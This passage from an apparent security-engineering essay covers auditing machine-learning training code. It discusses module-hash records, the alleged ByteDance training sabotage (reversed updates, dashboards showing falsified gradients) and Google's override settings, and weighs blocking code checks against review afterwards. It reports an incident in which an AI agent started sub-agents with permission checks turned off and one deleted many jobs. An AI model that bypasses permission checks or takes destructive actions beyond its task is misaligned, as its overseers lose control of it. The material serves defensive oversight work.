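Swapping the two run numbers lists the modules that only run 16 loaded. A module that appears in both lists changed between the runs, and a module in only one list was new or had disappeared. The reviewer then compares the two versions of each changed file line by line, using the runs' snapshots. The reviewer also compares settings, environment variables and package versions, because changing a learning rate in a configuration file doesn't change any module's hash.

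A module can be missing from one run's list for reasons unrelated to the code. The recorder may have made the list before the module was imported, or the run may never have triggered a lazy import. The reviewer should compare lists made at the same stage of each run, such as the first checkpoint.

This comparison is worth the trouble because the code is usually the only place where a change is readable. Cesarano and Monperrus note that people can read the differences between two versions of a training script, but comparing two sets of weights produces billions of changed numbers whose effect nobody can work out by inspection.

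Even so, the list of differences can be long. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* compares the clean version 2.6.1 of PyTorch Lightning with the malicious 2.6.3. Besides the attackers' changes, 28 files differed because of three months of ordinary development. If the changes to only one of those files had made a model worse, and the effect was large enough to see, a team could find the file in about five training runs by halving the set of candidates each time.

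### The ByteDance case

In November 2024, the Chinese technology company ByteDance sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July of that year to disrupt other people's training runs (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*). ByteDance described rumours that the case involved more than 8,000 GPUs and losses in the millions of dollars as "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, 2024).

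Much of the technical detail comes from an account that some of his former colleagues published in October 2026. The intern disputes the accusation of sabotage. He says he stopped another intern's programs about five times over ten days, and denies tampering with the underlying code. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which summarises the colleagues' account, warns that it is one side's statement and that he had not yet responded to its details. The colleagues describe the following events:

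1. In March 2024, an image-generation project called LlamaGen began producing coloured noise. Its lead researcher spent weeks adjusting the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, and checking the storage system. Training recovered after he downloaded the text model's files again and restricted access to them.
2. From May, runs for a video-generation project called Goku kept crashing or diverging. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked on the problem in shifts around the clock.
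3. Early on 30 July, an engineer who was examining one unreliable machine found an altered copy of PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`, which decides which training examples each rank reads. The altered version took its random seed from the machine's clock, so ranks read overlapping data in an order that nobody could reproduce.
4. The machine's log of remote logins showed that, apart from the people responsible for it, only the intern had logged in during the relevant period.
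5. On 31 July, investigators found scripts in the intern's storage directory that matched the faults. One reversed the direction of some weight updates, and another enlarged the gradients while reporting normal values to the team's dashboards.

By this account, it took more than four months from the first symptoms to find the altered file, and about one more day to find the scripts. If the interference began in June, as ByteDance says, the search took two months at most.

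The colleagues also say they later found a function in old commits that explained the noise in LlamaGen. It added random values to the text data and rescaled the result, so the usual statistics looked normal. A list of loaded Python modules would not have revealed the damaged data, because the data was not code. The team would also have needed hashes of the input files.

*Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an earlier page by the accusers, says that the changes to PyTorch were inside Docker containers, which git did not track, so the commit would not have shown the altered sampler. A single query comparing the hashes of the loaded PyTorch files with those of the official release would probably have exposed it. Restoring each file's modification time, as the alleged scripts did, would have affected only checks that rely on timestamps. The hashes would still have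 needed protection from an attacker with administrator rights.

None of the records described in the account is conclusive on its own. The login log shows that a person was on the machine but not which files he changed, and the altered sampler does not identify its author. The scripts, if genuine, link the login to the altered sampler. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the public profiles of some of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku project. This is better evidence that the document is authentic than that each claim in it is true.

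A court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. ByteDance's appeal is pending. The award does not confirm the colleagues' technical account.

The colleagues say the intern attended the daily debugging meetings, where engineers discussed what they suspected and what they would test next. When sabotage is possible, it seems wise to have a small group run the queries and keep the results to themselves until they have copied the evidence.

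### Finding a change and judging it

Queries can reduce two thousand modules to the five that nobody has reviewed. A person still has to read those five, and people miss a lot. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. They found 2.33 on average, and nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

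Those reviewers at least knew what kind of flaw to look for. Web vulnerabilities follow familiar patterns, such as inserting a user's text directly into a database command, but flaws in training code often don't. If a diff shows that a number in `losses.py` changed from 0.5 to 0.7, the reviewer can't tell whether this was a mistake, an experiment or sabotage without knowing what the researcher intended. Asking the researcher settles most cases, but it is less useful if the researcher is the suspect.

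The amount of code to review is also growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but developers reverse only the changes whose problems they notice, and a loss function that makes a model slightly worse might stay in place for years. Unless the company also doubled its review time, each change got less attention.

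A team can reduce the work by reviewing each version of a file only once. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 200 runs in a week each contain five unreviewed modules, and each module takes six minutes to read. Reading them all separately would take 100 hours. If the 1,000 entries contain only 150 distinct hashes, because many runs load the same edited files, the reading takes 15 hours. The reviewer can start with code that directly affects the weights, such as the loss function, the optimizer and the data sampler, and leave plotting scripts until last. The order should not depend entirely on file names, because any module can replace a function in another.

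### Running part of the training again

A reviewer can also check the record by using it. If the recorded code is what ran, restoring it and repeating part of the training should give nearly the same results:

1. Restore the code from the snapshot and start it in the recorded container image. Confirm that it loads modules with the recorded hashes.
2. Load a checkpoint from the original run.
3. Train for a fixed number of steps with the same data, settings and number of GPUs.
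4. Compare the loss at each step, and the weights at the end, with those of the original run.

The checkpoint has to contain the optimizer's state as well as the weights. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses both in every update. Guo (2026), in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, calculates how quickly old gradients fade from these averages. At common settings, a gradient's contribution falls to about 37% of its initial value after roughly 10 steps in the first average and 1,000 in the second. If the reviewer restores the weights but starts the averages from zero, the rerun can differ for many hundreds of steps even with the correct code.

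The checkpoint also needs the state of the random number generators and the position in the training data. A seed taken from the clock, like the one in the altered ByteDance sampler, makes a rerun read different data unless somebody logged the value. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) surveys how machine-learning frameworks handle randomness and finds insecure methods of assigning seeds, which is a reason to record the seeds each process used as well as the one in the configuration file.

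#### Asking new questions of an old run

Rerunning a segment can also produce information that nobody recorded the first time. *Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for this named Flor. During training, Flor saves checkpoints in the background, adjusting how often it saves to keep the slowdown below a limit the user sets, such as 7%. Afterwards, the user adds logging statements to the code, and Flor reruns only the parts needed to produce the new output and restores the saved results of the others. In the paper's tests, this was orders of magnitude faster than retraining from the beginning.

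With hindsight logging, a reviewer could add a statement that counts the short answers ignored by the edited line in `losses.py`, which a line trace can't do, then rerun a few segments from different stages of training. The count is meaningful only if the reviewer has restored the right version of `losses.py`, so it makes sense to compare the rerun's loss values with the original ones. The added statement must not draw random numbers or change any variables that training uses.

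#### How close is close enough?

A rerun on GPUs seldom matches the original bit for bit, even with the same random seeds, because of rounding differences. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) repeated identical training runs and found that such low-level causes could change a model's accuracy by up to 2.9%.

Calling `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch choose routines with repeatable results and raise an error if an operation has none. Some of NVIDIA's routines also need the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` to be set. Even then, PyTorch does not guarantee the same results on a different version or a different type of hardware.

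How much these settings slow training varies widely. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports overheads of up to 746%, 241% and 196% on different types of GPU. At 746%, an hour of training would take almost eight and a half hours. Many models slow down far less, so a team should time its own. It also has to decide before training starts whether to use the settings. If the original run used faster, less predictable routines, a deterministic rerun will give the same answer every time, but that answer will still differ slightly from the original.

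If a run can't be repeated exactly, the reviewer needs to know how much the results vary when the code is the same. Suppose a team repeats a 200-step segment 20 times with unchanged code and finds that the final loss has a standard deviation of 0.004. If the original run's single final loss for that segment is within about 0.008 (two standard deviations) of the average, the difference is unremarkable, and a code change with a smaller effect could go undetected.

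More repeats help when comparing two candidate versions of a file, but the number rises quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs about this many repeats of each version, where *s* is the standard deviation:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²

For a difference of 0.001, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 16, or about 250 repeats of each version. Detecting half that difference would require about 1,000.

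The first step after the checkpoint is often a better one to check, before small rounding differences grow. For example, if the loss is a main term of 2.10 plus 0.5 times a second term of 0.40, it equals 2.30. With a weight of 0.7, the loss on the same batch is 2.38. Rounding would normally cause a difference much smaller than 0.08, so one step could be enough to show which version of `losses.py` the run used.

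This works only if the changed code affects the chosen step. A batch with no short answers gives the same loss with or without the line that ignores them. Code that acts at random is even harder to test. One of the scripts in the ByteDance account allegedly made a process skip the exchange of gradients between GPUs with a probability between about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 2.1 million, which would freeze the whole job. If that probability applied to each exchange and every GPU took part in ten exchanges per step, a 1,000-step test on a single eight-GPU machine would have 80,000 chances to fail, and so a 4 to 26% chance of freezing. The same 1,000 steps on 400 GPUs would have 4 million chances, enough for about 2 to 15 failures if somebody restarted the job each time. This would fit the colleagues' account that the engineers saw machines fail in the cluster and then behave normally when tested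 alone.

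## When a record can stand in for a check that blocks

A launcher can refuse a job within seconds, whereas the reviews described so far take hours or weeks and usually begin after the code has started running. Some organisations still choose review for part of their work, and their enforcement software often has settings for it. An audit-only mode compares each job with the rules, logs any violation and lets the job run. An emergency override lets a person start a job that the software would otherwise block.

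### How Google relaxes its own check

Google runs most of its services on Borg, a system that schedules jobs across its clusters. Each job runs under a service identity, an account whose permissions determine what data the job can read. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes, as of May 2024, how the company controls which code can use each identity:

1. The owners of a service write a policy for its identity. By default, the code and the configuration, including command-line options, must come from Google's repository, where changes generally need approval from an engineer other than the author. The build system must also have signed a record that traces the program to its source.
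2. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If the job complies, the controller starts it and issues the credentials it needs to contact other services.
3. If the job doesn't comply, the controller refuses it, even if the person who submitted it is otherwise authorised to run the service.
4. At least once a day, another process checks the jobs that are already running and notifies the owners of any that break the current policy.

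At Google, services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy. Some require no prior approval, only a record that lets the company trace the code to its source. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if nobody ever submitted it to the repository.

In an emergency, a developer can override the block by setting a flag and giving a reason. Google then logs the job's details, the reason and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies its central security team and the team that owns the identity.

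Google Cloud also says human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code. Google uses "alternative controls" there, but the document doesn't describe them, so other teams can cite it as a precedent for treating research code differently but can't copy the design.

### The same settings on Kubernetes

Google sells a similar check for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. A customer's policy can use either of two enforcement modes. `ENFORCED_BLOCK_AND_AUDIT_LOG` blocks a container that violates the policy, while `DRYRUN_AUDIT_LOG_ONLY` logs the violation and admits the container as if someone had used the override, according to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization v1 API*.

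The override is one line in the job's description, `image-policy.k8s.io/break-glass: "true"`. Google logs every use, even on jobs that would have passed anyway. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes no field for a reason. On Cloud Run, Google does ask for a reason and copies it to the log, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (Cloud Run)*.

The four arrangements differ mainly in who finds out:

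| | Who finds out | How soon | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg, daily check | The service's owners | Within about a day | The owners are supposed to reduce the risk |
| Borg, override | The owners and central security | When someone uses it | No fixed procedure in the document |
| Kubernetes, dry run | Anyone who reads the log | The customer decides | The customer decides |
| Kubernetes, override | Anyone who reads the log or sets up an alert | The customer decides | The customer decides |

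None of these documents sets a deadline for finishing a review, so a team that adopts either mode has to add one.

A blocking check can also become audit-only by accident. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* lists a "fail open" message, which means the checking service was unavailable and Kubernetes let the job start. Somebody should review those jobs too.

Lees and Chuvakin (2025) write in *How Google Does It* that Google began with dry runs, which revealed existing problems such as outdated software, but its operations team spent more time fixing issues than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically monitors only briefly, to test the rules, before it starts blocking. Lees and Chuvakin still advise newcomers to begin with a dry run. Their account is mostly about production services, which change less often than a researcher's experiments, so the right balance between monitoring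 and blocking could be different for training code.

A run that passes a blocking check still needs an import record. The Kubernetes check examines a container image. If the example run used an approved image, it would pass the check and then load `schedule_v2.py` from the shared directory, which is outside the image.

### Why a team might prefer records

The main argument for records is the amount of code. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, but this hardly matters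 to a reviewer, because unproductive code takes just as long to read.

Automated review can take over some of the reading. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and concluded that automated review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three. That makes automated review useful, but the rate is too low for a team to treat its approval as proof that code is safe.

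Blocks also encourage workarounds, which is why Dower prefers detection. A researcher could move files to the shared directory or find a colleague who approves everything without reading it. Researchers have little reason to avoid a record that takes none of their time.

People may also behave more carefully if they know somebody will see what they ran. This seems plausible for a colleague tempted to skip a review, provided somebody follows up on violations. A record won't deter malware or an intruder using a stolen account, and nobody should rely on it to deter an AI agent.

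### Harms that finish before the review starts

The strongest argument against relying on records is that some code does all its damage in the first few seconds. In the LiteLLM attack, an affected team could have used a perfect log to find which keys to replace, but the attackers would already have had those keys.

Records can also be missing when they are needed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of that report, describes a case in which an employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

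In the other case, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off the filters that block dangerous biology requests for all traffic from the roughly 50,000 outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. The same setting turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged, so none of it reached a reviewer. Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because it had kept transcripts separately. It searched them and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

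How much a late review can achieve depends on whether the harm can still be undone:

| Harm | What the team can still do | When it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| A wasted run | Stop the job and train again | Hour by hour, as the job uses computing time |
| A wrong result | Correct or withdraw it | When people have acted on it |
| A model trained with hidden changes | Return to a checkpoint from before the change | When outsiders have the weights, or another model has learned from its output |
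| Stolen credentials | Cancel them and issue new ones | When the thief uses them, possibly within minutes |
| Copied weights | Investigate and prevent another theft | When the copy leaves the network |

The same code can belong in more than one row. If a reviewer notices the replaced `clip_gradients` at the first checkpoint, the team has wasted part of a run. If nobody notices until customers have downloaded the model, the team can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one.

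### Comparing the expected losses

A rough calculation can help a team choose between the two controls. It needs these quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a run contains bad code.
- *q* is the chance that a review after launch finds it.
- *t* is the delay, in days, between the start of the harm and its discovery.
- *B* is the loss before discovery. It consists of any immediate loss plus a daily loss multiplied by *t*.
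- *A* is the further loss if the review misses the code and the harm continues.
- *C* is the cost of blocking one run until somebody approves it, including the researcher's wait and the approver's time.

If the team relies on records, its expected loss per run is:

*p* × (*B* + (1 − *q*) × *A*)

Suppose for now that a block stops all bad code, so that its only cost is *C*. The team should then prefer records when the result of the formula is smaller than *C*. Here are two invented cases, one with a mistake in `losses.py` and one with code that copies a valuable model's weights to an outside server:

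| | Mistake in the loss function | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| *q* | 80% | 80% |
| *t* | 2 days | 2 days |
| *B* | $2,000, at $1,000 a day | $50 million, all in the first hour |
| *A* | $20,000 | $5 million |
| *C* | $300 | $300 |
| Expected loss with records | 0.01 × ($2,000 + 0.2 × $20,000) = **$60** | 0.0001 × ($50 million + 0.2 × $5 million) = **$5,100** |

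For the mistake, records cost a fifth as much as blocking. Blocking becomes cheaper if more than 5% of runs contain such a mistake, or if reviewers take more than 26 days to find it, with the other numbers unchanged. A team can therefore rely on records for this kind of harm if it reviews them promptly.

For the copied weights, blocking is 17 times cheaper than keeping records. Faster review doesn't help, because the whole loss occurs in the first hour, and even perfect review reduces the expected loss only from $5,100 to $5,000. With these losses, records would be cheaper only if the chance of bad code were below 1 in 170,000.

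A different block can change this. If network restrictions stop 99 of every 100 attempts to send the weights out, the expected loss falls to $51, and the team can again let unapproved code run. The break-even point is stopping about 94% of attempts. Limiting how fast data can leave the cluster also helps, because it makes an immediate loss gradual. At 10 MB a second, 2 TB of weights would take more than two days to copy, which gives a reviewer time to intervene. A speed limit won't protect a password, because it is only a few bytes long.

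Assuming a perfect block is generous, since the person who approves code before launch can miss the same things as a reviewer afterwards. If approvers also find 80% of bad code, the expected cost of blocking rises to $344 for the mistake and $1,400 for the weights, but the preferred choice stays the same in both cases. If both reviews are equally good, records are cheaper when *p* × *q* × *B* is less than *C*. *A* drops out because both reviewers miss the same code.

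The detection rate of 80% may be too high, given that developers in the 2013 code-review experiment found only a third of the vulnerabilities on average. *p* is even harder to estimate, and it changes with the policy, because an attacker who learns that a team no longer blocks unapproved code is more likely to try that route. An average is also a poor guide to a loss the organisation could not survive. A company might reasonably pay for a block that looks too expensive in this calculation if the alternative is a small chance of losing its most valuable model.

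### What Anthropic and RAND say

Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment describes a mixture of blocking checks and later review. People review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, which covers most of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only "some research code". An automated reviewer also checks proposed changes, but it is mainly relevant to infrastructure because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently.

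Anthropic applies its stricter blocks to the model weights. A second employee has to approve access to them, network limits slow large transfers out of sensitive environments, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic describes its after-the-fact monitoring as a significant defence against "the threats that we can recover from", which is close to the distinction between reversible and irreversible harms. It says its weight security is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

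These are the company's own descriptions of its controls, but some separate evidence exists of how they work in practice. The same assessment discloses two incidents in which a model accidentally deleted many cluster jobs. Automated monitoring flagged both, but the review process did not bring them to a researcher's attention. According to ai.rud.is, after the later incident with the unlogged agents, Anthropic introduced blocks that it says would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks.

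*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by attempting tasks, for several weeks while it built new monitoring. Most of the training resumed, but some environments were to stay paused until someone had reviewed them manually. The pause is better evidence than a policy statement would be that a laboratory will accept delays to research, at least for its riskiest work.

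Other commitments are still plans. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and to use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. It has also built extremely secure prototype environments to measure how much they slow work, but the roadmap gives no results. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

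A promise of later review can be so loose that a reviewer has no date on which the review is late. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, a goal the company retired in October 2026 let it temporarily deploy a new model internally before completing an alignment audit, as long as the audit followed "within a reasonable period of time".

RAND, a US research organisation, has looked at the cost of stronger security. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's 2024 work on protecting model weights to the techniques used to build models. They define five security levels, based partly on expert judgement:

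- Levels 1 and 2 consist of ordinary good practice and add little work.
- Level 3, meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, includes auditing outside packages and fixing their versions. Organisations should expect "noticeable constraints" on how flexibly they can work.
- Level 4, for leading state-sponsored attackers, requires reproducible builds of key software and forbids AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation's own systems.
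- Level 5 allows no exceptions to strict operating rules, even if systems are down.

Google's override would violate the last of these rules, because Google's first priority in an emergency is to restore the service. That priority makes sense for Google, since an outage affects its users immediately. The rule also makes sense for protecting secrets, because the theft of a secret can't be undone.

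Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that the levels describe what protection would require, not which level an organisation should choose. They also focus more on theft than on faulty training code. Their work supports keeping strict controls around secrets, but it can't show whether each edit to a loss function needs approval.

### Conditions for letting unapproved code run

The example run contains an edited loss function, an untracked sampler and a plugin from a directory that many people can change. A team could reasonably let it start if a mistake would only waste computing time or produce a model that nobody has used yet. To keep any harm within those limits, the team has to restrict what the run can access.

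**Network and credential limits stay in force.** The two machines need to reach each other, the training data and the log server, but not the internet. The run's credentials should let it read its own dataset and write to one storage folder. If `tokenpack` is malicious, it could still damage the run's output, but it would have few useful secrets to steal and no easy way to send them out. If the run fine-tunes the company's most valuable model, every rank has to read those weights and the network restrictions become the only barrier to theft, so the team should probably require approval for the code as well.

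**Recording is on by default.** The launcher should start the recorder and send its output to a server that the researcher can't alter. Relaxing the code check must not turn off the recording. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, one setting controlled both. That mistake is easy to make when an engineer wants to disable a check that is getting in the way.

**A missing record counts as a violation.** Otherwise, breaking the recorder would be the easiest way to avoid a review. If the example run should have 208 process logs and only 207 arrive, the team should treat the run as if it had loaded unapproved code. The launcher can stop a job whose recorders don't report within the first few minutes. If a log disappears later, the launcher can mark every checkpoint after that as unreviewed.

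**Each review has an owner and a deadline.** The owner should be a named person who didn't write the code and has the authority to stop the run. Two working days may be soon enough for an ordinary experiment. The review also has to finish before the harm becomes permanent, so the team needs a block at that point. For example, checkpoints could stay in a restricted folder until the reviewer has approved the list of unreviewed modules. Researchers could still experiment with the model, but nobody could release it or use its output to train another one.

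The team also has to decide in advance what happens when a reviewer finds a violation or misses the deadline. For a forgotten commit, it may be enough to save the missing file and approve it. For a module that nobody can explain, the owner should stop the job, preserve the records and replace any credentials the run could read. If the deadline passes without a decision, the launcher could pause the job at its next checkpoint. If reviewers often miss the deadline, the team has too few of them for the amount of unapproved code it allows, and it should restore the block for new runs until the reviewers catch up.
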